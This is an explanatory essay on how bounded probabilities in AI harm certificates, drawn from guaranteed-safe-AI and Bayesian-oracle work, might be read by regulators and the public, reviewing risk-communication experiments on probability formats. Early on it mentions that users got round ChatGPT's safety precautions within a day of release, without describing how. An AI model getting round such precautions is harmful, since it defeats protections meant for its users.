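# Communicating tiny and imprecise probabilities of harm from AI to regulators and the public

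## What does "at most one in a million per year" assert?

A harm certificate is a document that states a bound on the probability that an AI system causes a specified harm, together with the assumptions under which the bound holds. The bound might be very small, such as one in a million per year. An official would use the certificate to decide whether the system may operate, while a member of the public might see the number in a news story that omits most of the assumptions. Risk communication, the field that studies how people understand statements about danger, can examine how these readers interpret the number. Before turning to that field's experiments, we need to establish what the number means when read correctly.

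### How a computation yields a bound

The idea comes from older industries, where regulators already hold aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices to strict certification standards. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that comparably dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. They think testing alone is not enough, because testers can miss faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

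Their alternative has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's environment, used to compute what would follow from a given output of the AI. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier uses both to produce a guarantee about the AI system. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other road users, the weather and the car's own parts, and the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules. The verifier would have to show that the car follows the rules, or that it has at most a small probability of breaking them.

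Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 by the strength of their guarantees. "At most" has its literal meaning only from level 9 upward, where the true probability of failure is no greater than the verifier's figure. (A formal proof of safety is the special case where that figure is zero.) Even then, the guarantee is relative to the world model. Their definition also allows something weaker, an estimate of an upper bound that approaches a correct bound as the verifier gets more computing power. Two certificates could therefore both read "at most one in a million" even though one gives a bound and the other gives only a current estimate of one.

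Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller by hand. They probably can't do so for a system that deals with people or a whole economy, and several candidate models will fit the data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out a bound for this case in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They picture a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions of harm, the result may be lower than the correct member's prediction. The highest prediction can't be, so it is a safe upper bound on the probability of harm.

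Real theories are not equally plausible. Bengio and colleagues therefore give each theory a posterior weight, which is proportional to its prior weight (its plausibility before the data) times the probability it gave to the data. A theory sits on the committee if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory more plausible than it. Their main result for realistic data, where one observation may depend on earlier ones, is then:

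Suppose α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of harm under the true theory is no higher than the highest probability of harm under any theory on the committee.

The bound holds "with probability at least 1 − δ" because an unlucky run of observations may leave the true theory with so little weight that it is excluded from the set of theories considered. The highest prediction of harm among the remaining theories may then be too low. The chance of this is at most δ. A smaller δ requires a smaller α, which adds far-fetched theories to the set, and one of those may predict a great deal of harm. The result gives no guarantee if the true theory had no prior weight.

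Bengio and colleagues tested this on a toy problem, the "exploding bandit". An agent picks among ten actions with unknown payoffs, and a payoff above a threshold blows up the machine, which counts as harm. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, but it rarely rejected any when α was close to 1, and explosions were then frequent. When α was large, the estimate was usually too low for actions whose true probability of harm was one half. The figure therefore depends on the α that somebody chose, and a reader who sees only the figure can't tell what α was.

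### An example certificate

The following invented certificate will serve as the example from here on:

> Given model set M, the probability that one deployed system causes harm of class S in a year lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶.

10⁻⁶ means one in a million and 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion. The full sentence gives an event, a unit of exposure, a time span, a kind of figure and a condition. The headline version, "at most one in a million per year", keeps only the time span and the kind of figure, which is an upper bound.

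The event is harm of class S, and someone has to define S. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is vague, with borderline cases on which people disagree. They also describe a way for society to set limits by size, as a permitted yearly frequency for adverse events of a given magnitude. Certificates for "at least one death" and "at least a thousand deaths" could state the same number but would make very different claims.

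The unit of exposure is one deployed system. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for designers of patient decision aids, criticises the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it omits whose chance this is, and prefers "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". This mistake is easier to make in an AI certificate, where the unit could be an action, a conversation, one copy of a system or all copies together. The 2024 bound of Bengio and colleagues applies to a single action in its context. In their toy problem, where an episode lasts up to 25 actions, a harm probability of 0.1 per action gives about a 93 per cent chance of an explosion somewhere in the episode. To meet a yearly bound, a system that acts thousands of times a day therefore needs a far smaller probability of harm per action. Going from one system to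 many over many years multiplies the exposure again.

"At most one in a million per year" gives a range for the probability. The top of the range is an upper bound, meaning that the probability does not exceed it if the condition holds. It is not an estimate of the probability. If "at most one in a million" is true, then "at most one in a thousand" is also true, but less informative.

The condition "given model set M" makes the whole claim model-conditional, meaning that it is true only if at least one model in M is adequate. This may well be the weakest part of the claim, though it is easy to mistake for boilerplate. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper in the same research programme. Their safety result is relative to what one can reasonably anticipate from the available data, and they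 write that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough to recognise the relevant hazards. They also prove the result for a single predictor, and leave deployments in which several interact to future work.

### Three figures for one state of knowledge

Suppose M contains three models, and the assessor has given each a weight according to how well it fits the evidence.

| Model | Weight | Probability of harm per system per year | Weight × probability |
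|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.55 × 10⁻⁹ |
| B | 44.5% | 10⁻⁸ | 4.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| C | 0.5% | 10⁻⁶ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sum | 100% | | 10⁻⁸ |

The weighted average, 10⁻⁸ (one in a hundred million), is a natural best estimate, meaning the single value the assessor thinks most apt. The values range from 10⁻⁹ to an upper bound of 10⁻⁶. The assessor could truthfully report the best estimate, the upper bound or the range. The upper bound is a hundred times the best estimate, though both reflect the same beliefs. Half of the best estimate comes from model C, which the assessor considers very unlikely to be right.

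As in the toy problem, the bound depends on the assessor's choice of α. Suppose each of the three models started with a prior weight of at least 0.1. If α is 0.005, model C only just stays in the set of models used to calculate the bound. The bound is then 10⁻⁶, which the theorem guarantees with a probability of just under 95 per cent. If α is 0.01, model C is excluded, the bound falls to 10⁻⁸ and the probability of the guarantee falls to just under 90 per cent. The bound is now a hundred times lower, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed. In the first case, the theorem still allows a chance of about 5 per cent that the bound fails. That is 50,000 times the bound itself, so a certificate that gives 10⁻⁶ without the 95 per cent leaves out the larger of the two uncertainties.

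The best estimate needs the weights, and an assessor may have no good grounds for choosing them. Without them, the assessor is left with an imprecise probability, which is given as a range because the evidence does not single out a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with an urn of ninety marbles, thirty red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is one third, while the probability of drawing blue is known only to lie between zero and two thirds. The set of probability functions behind such a range is called a credal set, which the encyclopedia also explains as a committee whose members each hold one of the functions. An event's upper probability is the highest probability that any member gives it (10⁻⁶ in the example certificate), and its lower probability is the lowest.

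Formal work on AI already uses these sets. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) requires a credal set to be convex, meaning that it includes every weighted mixture of its members. Including mixtures of A, B and C doesn't change the range, because no mixture can fall outside it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies a related principle to build agents that judge each option by its worst expected result over the admissible models.

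A range of this sort looks exactly like two others that may be more familiar to readers. The first is the confidence interval. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would drive a million miles without a failure about 37 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent confidence limit from the same record is about three failures per million miles. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the 95 per cent is how often such intervals would contain the true value over very many studies, if all the assumptions were correct, and not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

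The second is a range of belief about an unknown rate, which statisticians call a credible interval. It has a stated probability of containing the true rate, and *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* argues that this interpretation requires first stating a prior. The range in the example certificate is a third kind, with no percentage attached. It gives the extremes over a set of models, but not how probable either end is. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of empirical studies, reports confusion between the first two kinds in every population studied, including people with long experience.

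### What experimenters measure

A correct certificate may still leave its reader with a wrong belief. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that safety documents can stop reflecting the understanding they once demonstrated, because decisions are hurried and AI now writes some of the documents. Using the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, they devised tests of whether the decision-maker can explain, challenge and revise the safety argument. They have not yet tried the tests on decision-makers.

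Most experiments that test risk communication on actual readers come from medicine, where researchers have compared ways of presenting health risks to patients and the public. These experiments measure at least three things: whether readers can find the number on the page or remember it later, how large the risk seems or feels to them, and what they decide or say they would do.

Remembering a probability, being alarmed by it and acting on it are separate effects, and one can occur without the others. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, note that "1 in 100" tends to make a probability seem larger than the equivalent "1%" does. They conclude from the whole review that no format is best for every purpose. An official might repeat "one in a million" correctly, find it alarming and still approve the system, and an experiment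 that tested only memory would count this as a success.

The evidence is also uneven. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) collects 218 findings on how well readers find, remember, compare, classify and calculate with single probabilities. Only five of these compared ways of showing uncertainty, which matters most for a bound. Their companion article, *Part 2*, covers perceptions, feelings and behaviour, and reports far stronger evidence that format changes perceptions than that it changes what people do.

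For the example certificate, four misreadings seem likely enough to need testing. Readers may take the bound for an estimate, and so put the risk in the three-model case a hundred times higher than the assessor does. They may round a tiny number down to zero. They may take "one in a million" for the total risk from all such systems rather than the risk from one. And they may drop "given model set M" and treat a result about three models as a result about the world. The first misreading makes the system look more dangerous than the assessor thinks it is, and the other three make it look safer. This could make the wording hard to draft, because a reminder that the true figure is probably far below the bound may correct the first misreading but encourage the second.

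## Can people tell one in a million from one in a thousand or one in a billion?

Most educated people know that one in a thousand is a bigger risk than one in a million. It is less clear that the difference affects how they judge a danger, particularly when they see only one number, as most readers of a harm certificate would. The difference is large across a fleet of 100,000 systems. A bound of one in a thousand per system per year allows, on average, up to a hundred harmful events a year. One in a million allows up to one every ten years, and one in a billion allows up to one every ten thousand years.

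### Numbers judged alone

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, told laypeople how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and tested whether they could judge the relative safety of different plants. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports that on average their participants would pay the same insurance premium against a risk of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Payments were also about the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000. Each participant saw only one of the probabilities.

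Kunreuther and colleagues explain the result using psychologist Christopher Hsee's concept of evaluability, which is how easily a reader can judge whether a number is large or small without something to compare it with. A $40 sandwich is easy to judge because most people have bought sandwiches. Few people have experience with probabilities of one in a million, so that figure and one in ten million both register as "small". Participants could judge the differences only when they had fairly rich context that included other scenarios on the same probability scale, such as fatal car accidents, that evoked their own feelings about risk.

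People who see two risks together can easily tell which is larger, but the amounts they would pay to reduce them still differ very little. Sunstein cites a survey by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues in which over 40 per cent of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death even when its probability changed a great deal. In a later survey on serious injuries, people offered only 20 per cent more for a reduction three times as large (12 in 100,000 rather than 4 in 100,000). In a study of hazardous waste, people even offered less as the reduction in risk grew.

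### When the outcome is frightening

People may neglect a probability more when the harm is called "cancer" than when it is called an "accident". Sunstein tested this on 83 law students at the University of Chicago, and *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports a repeat with 67 students at Harvard. The students read that arsenic in drinking water caused a small risk of cancer, and said the most they would pay to remove that risk. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. Half of the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, while the other half read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs.

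| School and description | Mean payment, 1 in 1,000,000 | Mean payment, 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

If payments were proportional to the risk, every ratio would be close to 10. All of them fall well short of that, even with the plain description, and the vivid description lowers the ratio at both schools. The Chicago answers to the plain description imply that preventing one cancer is worth $71 million when the risk is one in a million and $19 million when it is one in 100,000.

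These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 students each, and at Chicago the difference between the plain and vivid ratios was not statistically significant. The students also had to tick one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more", so anyone willing to pay $100 to avoid the smaller risk could not offer ten times as much to avoid the larger one. The vivid wording at Chicago raised the two average payments by similar sums, $62 and $47, which lowers their ratio even if people attend to the probability as much as before. Zeckhauser and Sunstein raise a related possibility, that people may want compensation for the outrage a risk provokes, whatever its probability.

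Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee found a starker contrast when they asked participants to imagine facing either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. For the shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. Sunstein also describes a comparison of nuclear waste with radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in basements. At the same stated risk, people found the waste far more threatening, and their outrage had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. If a certificate covers a harm that people dread or blame on a company, the class of harm may affect them more than a bound 1,000 or 10,000 times lower would.

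Specialists can also get these numbers wrong. In *The Five Neglects*, Berger, Brown and colleagues (2010) summarise the arsenic study and describe a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as ten times as great as one of 1 in 100,000, when it is a tenth as great.

### Zero, or far too much

Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat a tiny risk as no risk at all. Berger and colleagues call a version of this "consequence neglect", in which the probability looks so small that people stop thinking about the size of the loss. Their example is a large asteroid hitting the earth, which has a probability of perhaps 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million a year. They suggest that consequence neglect may explain why governments spend so little on preventing such an impact.

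Both failures appeared together in the insurance experiments reported in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993). *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987) gives an earlier, detailed account. Students sat in groups of eight and watched an experimenter put 100 red and white poker chips into a bag. Drawing a white chip earned everyone $1, while drawing a red chip cost anyone without insurance $4. The students bid for four insurance policies, and the four highest bidders each paid the fifth-highest bid, so no one had a reason to bid more or less than the insurance was worth to them.

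With one red chip in the bag, the probability of a loss was 1 per cent and the expected loss (the probability times the loss) was 4 cents. The average bid was about two and a half times the expected loss, whereas the two were close at probabilities of 20 per cent and above. But almost nobody bid near the average at 1 per cent. More than a quarter of the bids were zero, and many of the others were far above 4 cents. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 (an expected loss of 40 cents), the most common bid was $1 and the next most common was zero. The split between zero and high bids lasted through 50 rounds of practice.

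McClelland and colleagues think people first decide whether a risk is worth considering. Those who decide it isn't bid zero. The rest start from the full loss and adjust downwards, but on average they stopped short by only 2.3 per cent of the distance to the correct bid. For a 1 per cent chance of losing $4, that adds 9 cents to the correct bid of 4 cents, more than tripling it.

Bidding zero can be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, point out that finding out the probability of a rare event takes time and effort, which may put people off buying insurance even at a good price. Sunstein accepts that an individual may sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000. A regulator can't ignore it, because the same risk to each of 200 million people means about 400 victims.

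Many people may not consider probability at all when they judge a risk. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002), a review of research on rare and costly events, cites an experiment in which only 22 per cent of participants asked for probabilities when they weighed up risky business decisions. Even in a group that received precise probabilities, fewer than 20 per cent mentioned the word "probability" when they explained their thinking.

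Some people treat a tiny risk as zero and others are alarmed by it, even when large sums are at stake. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large amounts of money and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay and the others offered more. Raising the ambiguous probability a thousandfold had almost no effect on what people would pay, and their worry affected the amount much more than the probability they believed in. The range in the example certificate, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, is also a factor of a thousand.

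In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) looked for these effects in choices where people could lose everything. They gave 519 online participants between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth 10 cents per thousand, and offered them a choice of two gambles. The riskier gamble had a larger gain but a small chance of losing all their points. A slight majority chose the safer gamble when it carried no risk. When the safer gamble carried a 1 in 10,000 risk of total loss, most people chose the riskier one, although it was fifteen times as likely to lose them all their points.

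These participants did not round the small risk down to zero, since some avoided it when they could. They seem to have sorted the gambles into "risk" and "no risk", and to have compared the gains when both carried a risk. The number of points they could lose made no detectable difference. A second experiment, with 485 people and probabilities ten times larger, produced a similar reversal for a single choice, even though the safer gamble was now clearly better on average. But when participants chose a strategy for 2,000 plays, they no longer preferred the riskier gamble, which suggests they noticed the fifteenfold difference to some extent.

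The small stakes may explain part of this. For someone with 5,000 points, the difference between the two chances of ruin was worth about 7 points, or less than a tenth of a cent. Perfors and Van Dam reply that online participants take small payments seriously, and that people who ignored their own points total were probably not thinking in terms of money.

### A formula that runs out of data

Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight π(p), which is usually larger than p when p is small. For a small loss L, the most a person would pay for insurance is then π(p) × L. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the theory uses this formula:

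π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.69 for losses. With p = 0.01 the weight is about 0.04, so people treat a 1 per cent chance of loss roughly as a consistent person would treat a 4 per cent chance. A 1 per cent chance of losing $4 would then justify a bid of 16 cents. The average bid in the chip experiment was about 10 cents, which is also above the expected loss of 4 cents, so the formula gets the direction and rough size of the effect right.

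Putting p = 10⁻⁶ into the formula gives a weight of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or 72 times the probability. This is thin evidence that the public overweights a one-in-a-million risk by that much, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to the choices of 25 graduate students, who saw no probability below 1 per cent. Small changes in γ also have a large effect so far below the tested range. If γ is 0.61, their estimate for gains, the weight at 1 per cent rises only from 0.040 to 0.055, but the weight at one in a million triples.

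The formula also conflicts with the flat premiums that Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman found. It implies that people should pay about a fifth as much when a tiny probability falls tenfold, but participants in their study paid no less at 1 in 10 million than at 1 in 100,000. Kahneman and Tversky had warned in their original 1979 paper that people either ignore or overweight very unlikely events, so the weights are not well behaved near zero.

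McClelland and colleagues make the more basic objection that, at low probabilities, the weight averages people who pay nothing with people who pay too much, so it describes no typical person. They would instead model separately how many people pay and how much those people offer. Their own equations fit well at 1 per cent but can't be extended to one in a million either, because the equation for the share of people who bid anything gives a negative share for every probability below about 1 in 470.

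### From the laboratory to a certificate

The most obvious difference between the experiments and a harm certificate is the size of the probability. Perfors and Van Dam found no earlier laboratory task with a probability much below 1 in 200. Their own study used 1 in 10,000, which is still a hundred times the upper bound in the example certificate and 100,000 times the lower bound. The premium and arsenic studies do reach one in a million. Sunstein also mentions a study in which 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. None of these studies tested one in a billion. It would be surprising if people found that figure easier to judge, but we can only guess whether they would dismiss it or worry about it anyway.

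The participants were also mostly saying what they would pay to protect themselves, often with no real money involved, whereas an official decides on behalf of other people and may have training. In an experiment that McClelland and colleagues describe, students from finance and decision science classes traded insurance at prices near the expected loss even when the probability was low, but officials may not do as well. Participants in the chip experiment also knew the exact probability because they had seen the chips, whereas a certificate gives an upper bound that depends on a set of models.

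How readers respond to a bound may depend most on how many certificates they see. A newspaper reader who sees only "at most one in a million" is like the people who judged a single chemical plant, and would probably react much the same to one in a hundred thousand or one in ten million. An official who sees two certificates will at least notice which bound is lower, but the surveys that showed people two risks at once suggest that the official could still misjudge how much the difference is worth.

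### What should a tenfold difference change?

Economists usually say that a person should pay nearly ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, as long as both risks are small. That is a fair test for payments and for expected numbers of victims. A rating of concern on a scale from 1 to 7 can't always rise tenfold, so it is enough that people reliably rate the larger risk higher. A decision to approve or refuse a system should change only if the legal limit lies between the two risks. If the limit is one in 100,000, approving both a system with a risk of one in a million and another with a risk of one in ten million is not evidence that the decision-maker neglected probability.

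The experiments don't account for the fact that a certified bound can be ten times lower without the risk being ten times lower. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that no model in the set M is adequate, and that the probability of harm in that case would be one in a thousand per year. This adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, whatever the certified bound. If the bound falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the official's upper limit on the total risk falls about 90-fold, from one in a thousand to roughly 1.1 in 100,000. If the bound then falls to one in a billion, the upper limit drops by only about 9 per cent, so the official should react strongly to the first improvement but hardly at all to the second.

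## How do the unit, the time span and the comparison change the reading?

A drafter can write the example certificate's upper bound as 10⁻⁶, one in a million, 0.0001% or 10 in 10 million without changing the probability. Restating it for a longer period or for many systems gives a larger, more alarming number. One in a million per system per year can become a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful event in ten years across many systems. Readers react to both kinds of rewording, and although reacting to the format alone is a mistake, reacting to the larger total may correct an earlier underestimate of the risk.

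### Formats for a single number

Most of the evidence on formats comes from health research. The Making Numbers Meaningful project searched for studies up to 2020 that compared at least two ways of presenting a number to patients or the public. In their reviews of single probabilities, Ancker and colleagues call a conclusion "strong" when several credible findings agree, so the grade reflects consistency, not effect size. They distinguish the 1-in-X format, where the numerator is always 1 and the denominator varies (1 in 200), from a rate with a round denominator (5 in 1,000). An icon array is a grid of symbols, one for each person, with the affected people in a different colour.

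| Change of format | Effect on readers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-X instead of a rate or percentage | Probability seems larger and more worrying | Strong |
| 1-in-X instead of a rate or percentage | Stronger intention to act | Moderate |
| Percentage instead of a rate | No difference in how large the probability seems | Strong |
| Same denominator for several risks | Easier calculations | Strong |
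| Larger or smaller denominator for one risk | Unclear | Insufficient |
| Full icon array instead of a rate or percentage | Probability seems smaller | Strong |
| Full icon array added to a rate | No difference | Strong |
| Full icon array added to a 1-in-X figure | Probability seems smaller | Moderate |
| Icons for the affected people only, instead of a rate | Probability seems larger | Strong |

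A fixed denominator matters most to someone comparing certificates. Suppose one system has a bound of 1 in 40,000 and another 1 in 250,000. The larger denominator belongs to the smaller risk, and the reader has to divide to see how much smaller it is. If the certificates give 25 in a million and 4 in a million, the reader can see the difference at once. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues report strong evidence in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* that people calculate differences between risks more easily from rates than from 1-in-X figures. Ancker and colleagues note that there is only weak evidence that rates also help people pick out the larger risk.

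Reviews report conflicting findings on whether frequencies such as "5 in 100" are easier to recall and calculate with than percentages. Advice to clinicians still often favours frequencies, and *Beyond Fracture Probability* calls them consistently easier to understand, a claim the reviews don't support. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* found that participants judged side effects more likely when they saw frequencies rather than percentages in three of four scenarios. But two of the drugs had side-effect probabilities of 0.1% and 0.01%, and participants could answer only in whole percentages. Any answer above zero therefore overstated those risks at least tenfold and a hundredfold, respectively. Researchers who want to test a probability of one in a million will need a scale that accepts much smaller values.

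Extra digits probably don't help either. Single studies found that percentages with more decimal places seemed larger, were harder to remember and were trusted less. A certificate that gave its bound as 0.937 in a million would also suggest more precision than any set of models can support.

### The 1-in-X effect

People tend to judge a risk as more likely when it is written as "1 in X". This is the best-studied format effect, and the most awkward for a certificate that says "one in a million". Pighin, Savadori and colleagues (2011), in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, asked 63 women in an Italian maternity ward to imagine a trip to Kenya. Some read that the risk of malaria was 1 in 200, and others that it was 5 in 1,000, which is the same risk. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the probability was 3.8 for "1 in 200" and 3.1 for "5 in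 1,000". Average worry was 5.2 for "1 in 200" and 4.2 for "5 in 1,000". Both groups thought malaria equally severe.

In further experiments, the effect appeared again when 1 in 12 was compared with 10 in 120, but ratings hardly differed between 3 in 48 and 10 in 160, or between 2 in 5 and 40 in 100. The numerator of 1 therefore seems to matter, and a smaller denominator does not explain the effect. An icon array removed the effect, but asking readers to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar of white ones did not.

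This is surprising given an older finding called denominator neglect, in which people pay more attention to the top of a ratio than to the bottom. Offered a prize for drawing a red jelly bean, people tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans in 100 to a tray with 3 in 10. Denominator neglect would make 5 in 1,000 seem larger than 1 in 200, but the Italian patients thought the reverse. One difference is that people choosing between trays see both ratios, whereas each patient saw only one. Some researchers suspect that 1 in 200 seems larger because a single victim is easier to imagine. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, say that nobody has yet established when each effect is stronger.

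They also tested whether the format changes decisions about real money. Online participants received £1 and could either give up 5p or enter a lottery with a 5 per cent chance of losing it all. Fewer people chose the lottery when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". The difference remained when the certain loss was 6p, which made the lottery the better choice on average, but disappeared at 7p. The format can evidently change a decision when the options are close in value, but not when one is clearly better.

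The effect is moderate, at 0.42 standard deviations in a meta-analysis cited by Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2017) in *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios*. At that size, the typical reader of a 1-in-X figure would give a higher rating than about two thirds of the people who read the equivalent rate. People who are good with numbers are just as susceptible. The higher ratings also seem to be less accurate, since *1-in-X bias* found that 1-in-X figures led people to overestimate the stated probability by more than equivalent ratios did.

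Sirota and colleagues also found that when 131 British family doctors chose how to tell pregnant patients about a risk, they picked the 1-in-X format about 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they had learned that the patient was bad with numbers. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, conclude that strong evidence supports avoiding this format.

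That advice is hard to apply to the example certificate. "One in a million" has a numerator of 1, but it also has the round, fixed denominator that helps readers compare risks. "Ten in 10 million" would avoid the 1, but its denominator is even less familiar, and denominator neglect might make the risk seem larger. The smallest probability among the studies that Pighin, Bogani and colleagues review is about 1 in 3,800, the share of people testing positive for COVID-19 at a possible holiday destination, so the 1-in-X effect may well be weaker or stronger at one in a million. For a set of certificates, using "at most 1 in a million" alongside "at most 25 in a million" seems a sensible compromise, because the benefit of a common denominator is better established than any harm from the occasional 1.

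### Seeing a million

*Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that used a probability of about one in a million. In April 2021, American health authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after six cases of a rare blood clot in about 6.8 million doses. Two days later, the researchers showed about 1,050 people an account of the pause. The account gave the risk as 0.0001% of people, as 6 in 6.8 million people, or only as six cases. Half of the participants also had to scroll through a million dots, one of which was red.

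The wording made little difference. Participants who saw the dots reported a smaller increase in aversion to the vaccine, averaging 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for those who didn't. A second experiment with 851 people gave similar results. Adding 10,000 green dots for the lives the vaccine would save did not noticeably reduce aversion further. Fansher and colleagues suggest that scrolling may have worked by conveying how large a million is.

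A regulator can't infer from the lower aversion that people understood the risk better, because the experiment didn't measure how likely they thought the clot was. A million dots might reassure people about a risk that ought to worry them. An icon array also needs a definite number of red dots, so one red dot in a million would present the certificate's upper bound as an estimate. An array for the lower end of the range, one in a billion, would need a thousand pages of a million dots each.

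Scientific notation is shorter, but the reviews give no guidance on it. Ancker and colleagues list percentages, frequencies, counts and age-based figures among the numbers that researchers have tested, but not powers of ten. The notation is easy to misread, because 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ differ by one small character even though the first is a thousand times the second. A certificate that uses it for specialists should also give the number in words.

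### From one year to a lifetime

The probability of harm depends on the time span it covers. In 1978 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein illustrated this with the risk of driving in the United States. The chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, which seems negligible. But a driver makes about 40,000 trips in 50 years, and the chance of dying on any of them is about 1 per cent. Among students who read the lifetime figures, 39 per cent expected to use seat belts more often, compared with 10 per cent of those who read the single-trip figures. The researchers did not check whether the students' seat belt use changed.

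A "hundred-year flood" has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, so its chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found in 2006 that people saw more danger in a flood risk stated over a period such as 30 years than in one stated for a single year. People don't reliably convert a yearly risk into a longer-term one. Maya Bar-Hillel showed in 1973 that they tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely events will happen.

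A longer time span can also be used to frighten people, so it is not always better. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which a lifetime risk of heart disease seemed much larger to participants than a ten-year risk. They point out that the lifetime number was larger, so the participants may have read it correctly. A natural choice is the period over which the decision will apply. An official who grants a ten-year licence needs the ten-year figure, which for one system is at most 1 in 100,000 if the yearly bound holds in every year.

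The opposite conversion, from a probability to a waiting time, can make a risk seem remote. In another study in the same review, adding "1 case every 3,500 years" to a 1-in-X figure made the threat seem smaller and weakened people's intention to act. Adding a shorter interval had no effect. A developer could truthfully describe the certificate's bound as at most one harmful event per system every million years, even though a fleet of 100,000 systems could then cause one every ten years on average.

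### A fleet of 100,000 systems

Running 100,000 copies of the system for ten years gives a million system-years. If an average of one harmful event is expected in that time, the chance of at least one still depends on whether the copies fail independently or together.

If each system-year has an independent 10⁻⁶ probability of harm, the chance that one million system-years all pass without harm is (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power of one million, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one harmful event is therefore about 63 per cent.

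If the copies share a hidden fault, so that in any year either all of them cause harm or none does, the chance of harm somewhere in the fleet is the same as for one copy, 10⁻⁶ per year. If the years are independent, the chance over ten years is about 10⁻⁵, or 0.001 per cent.

| Probability per system-year | Average number of systems that cause harm in ten years | Chance of at least one, independent harms | Chance of at least one, all copies fail together |
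|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.000001% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 1% | 0.00001% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 63% | 0.001% |

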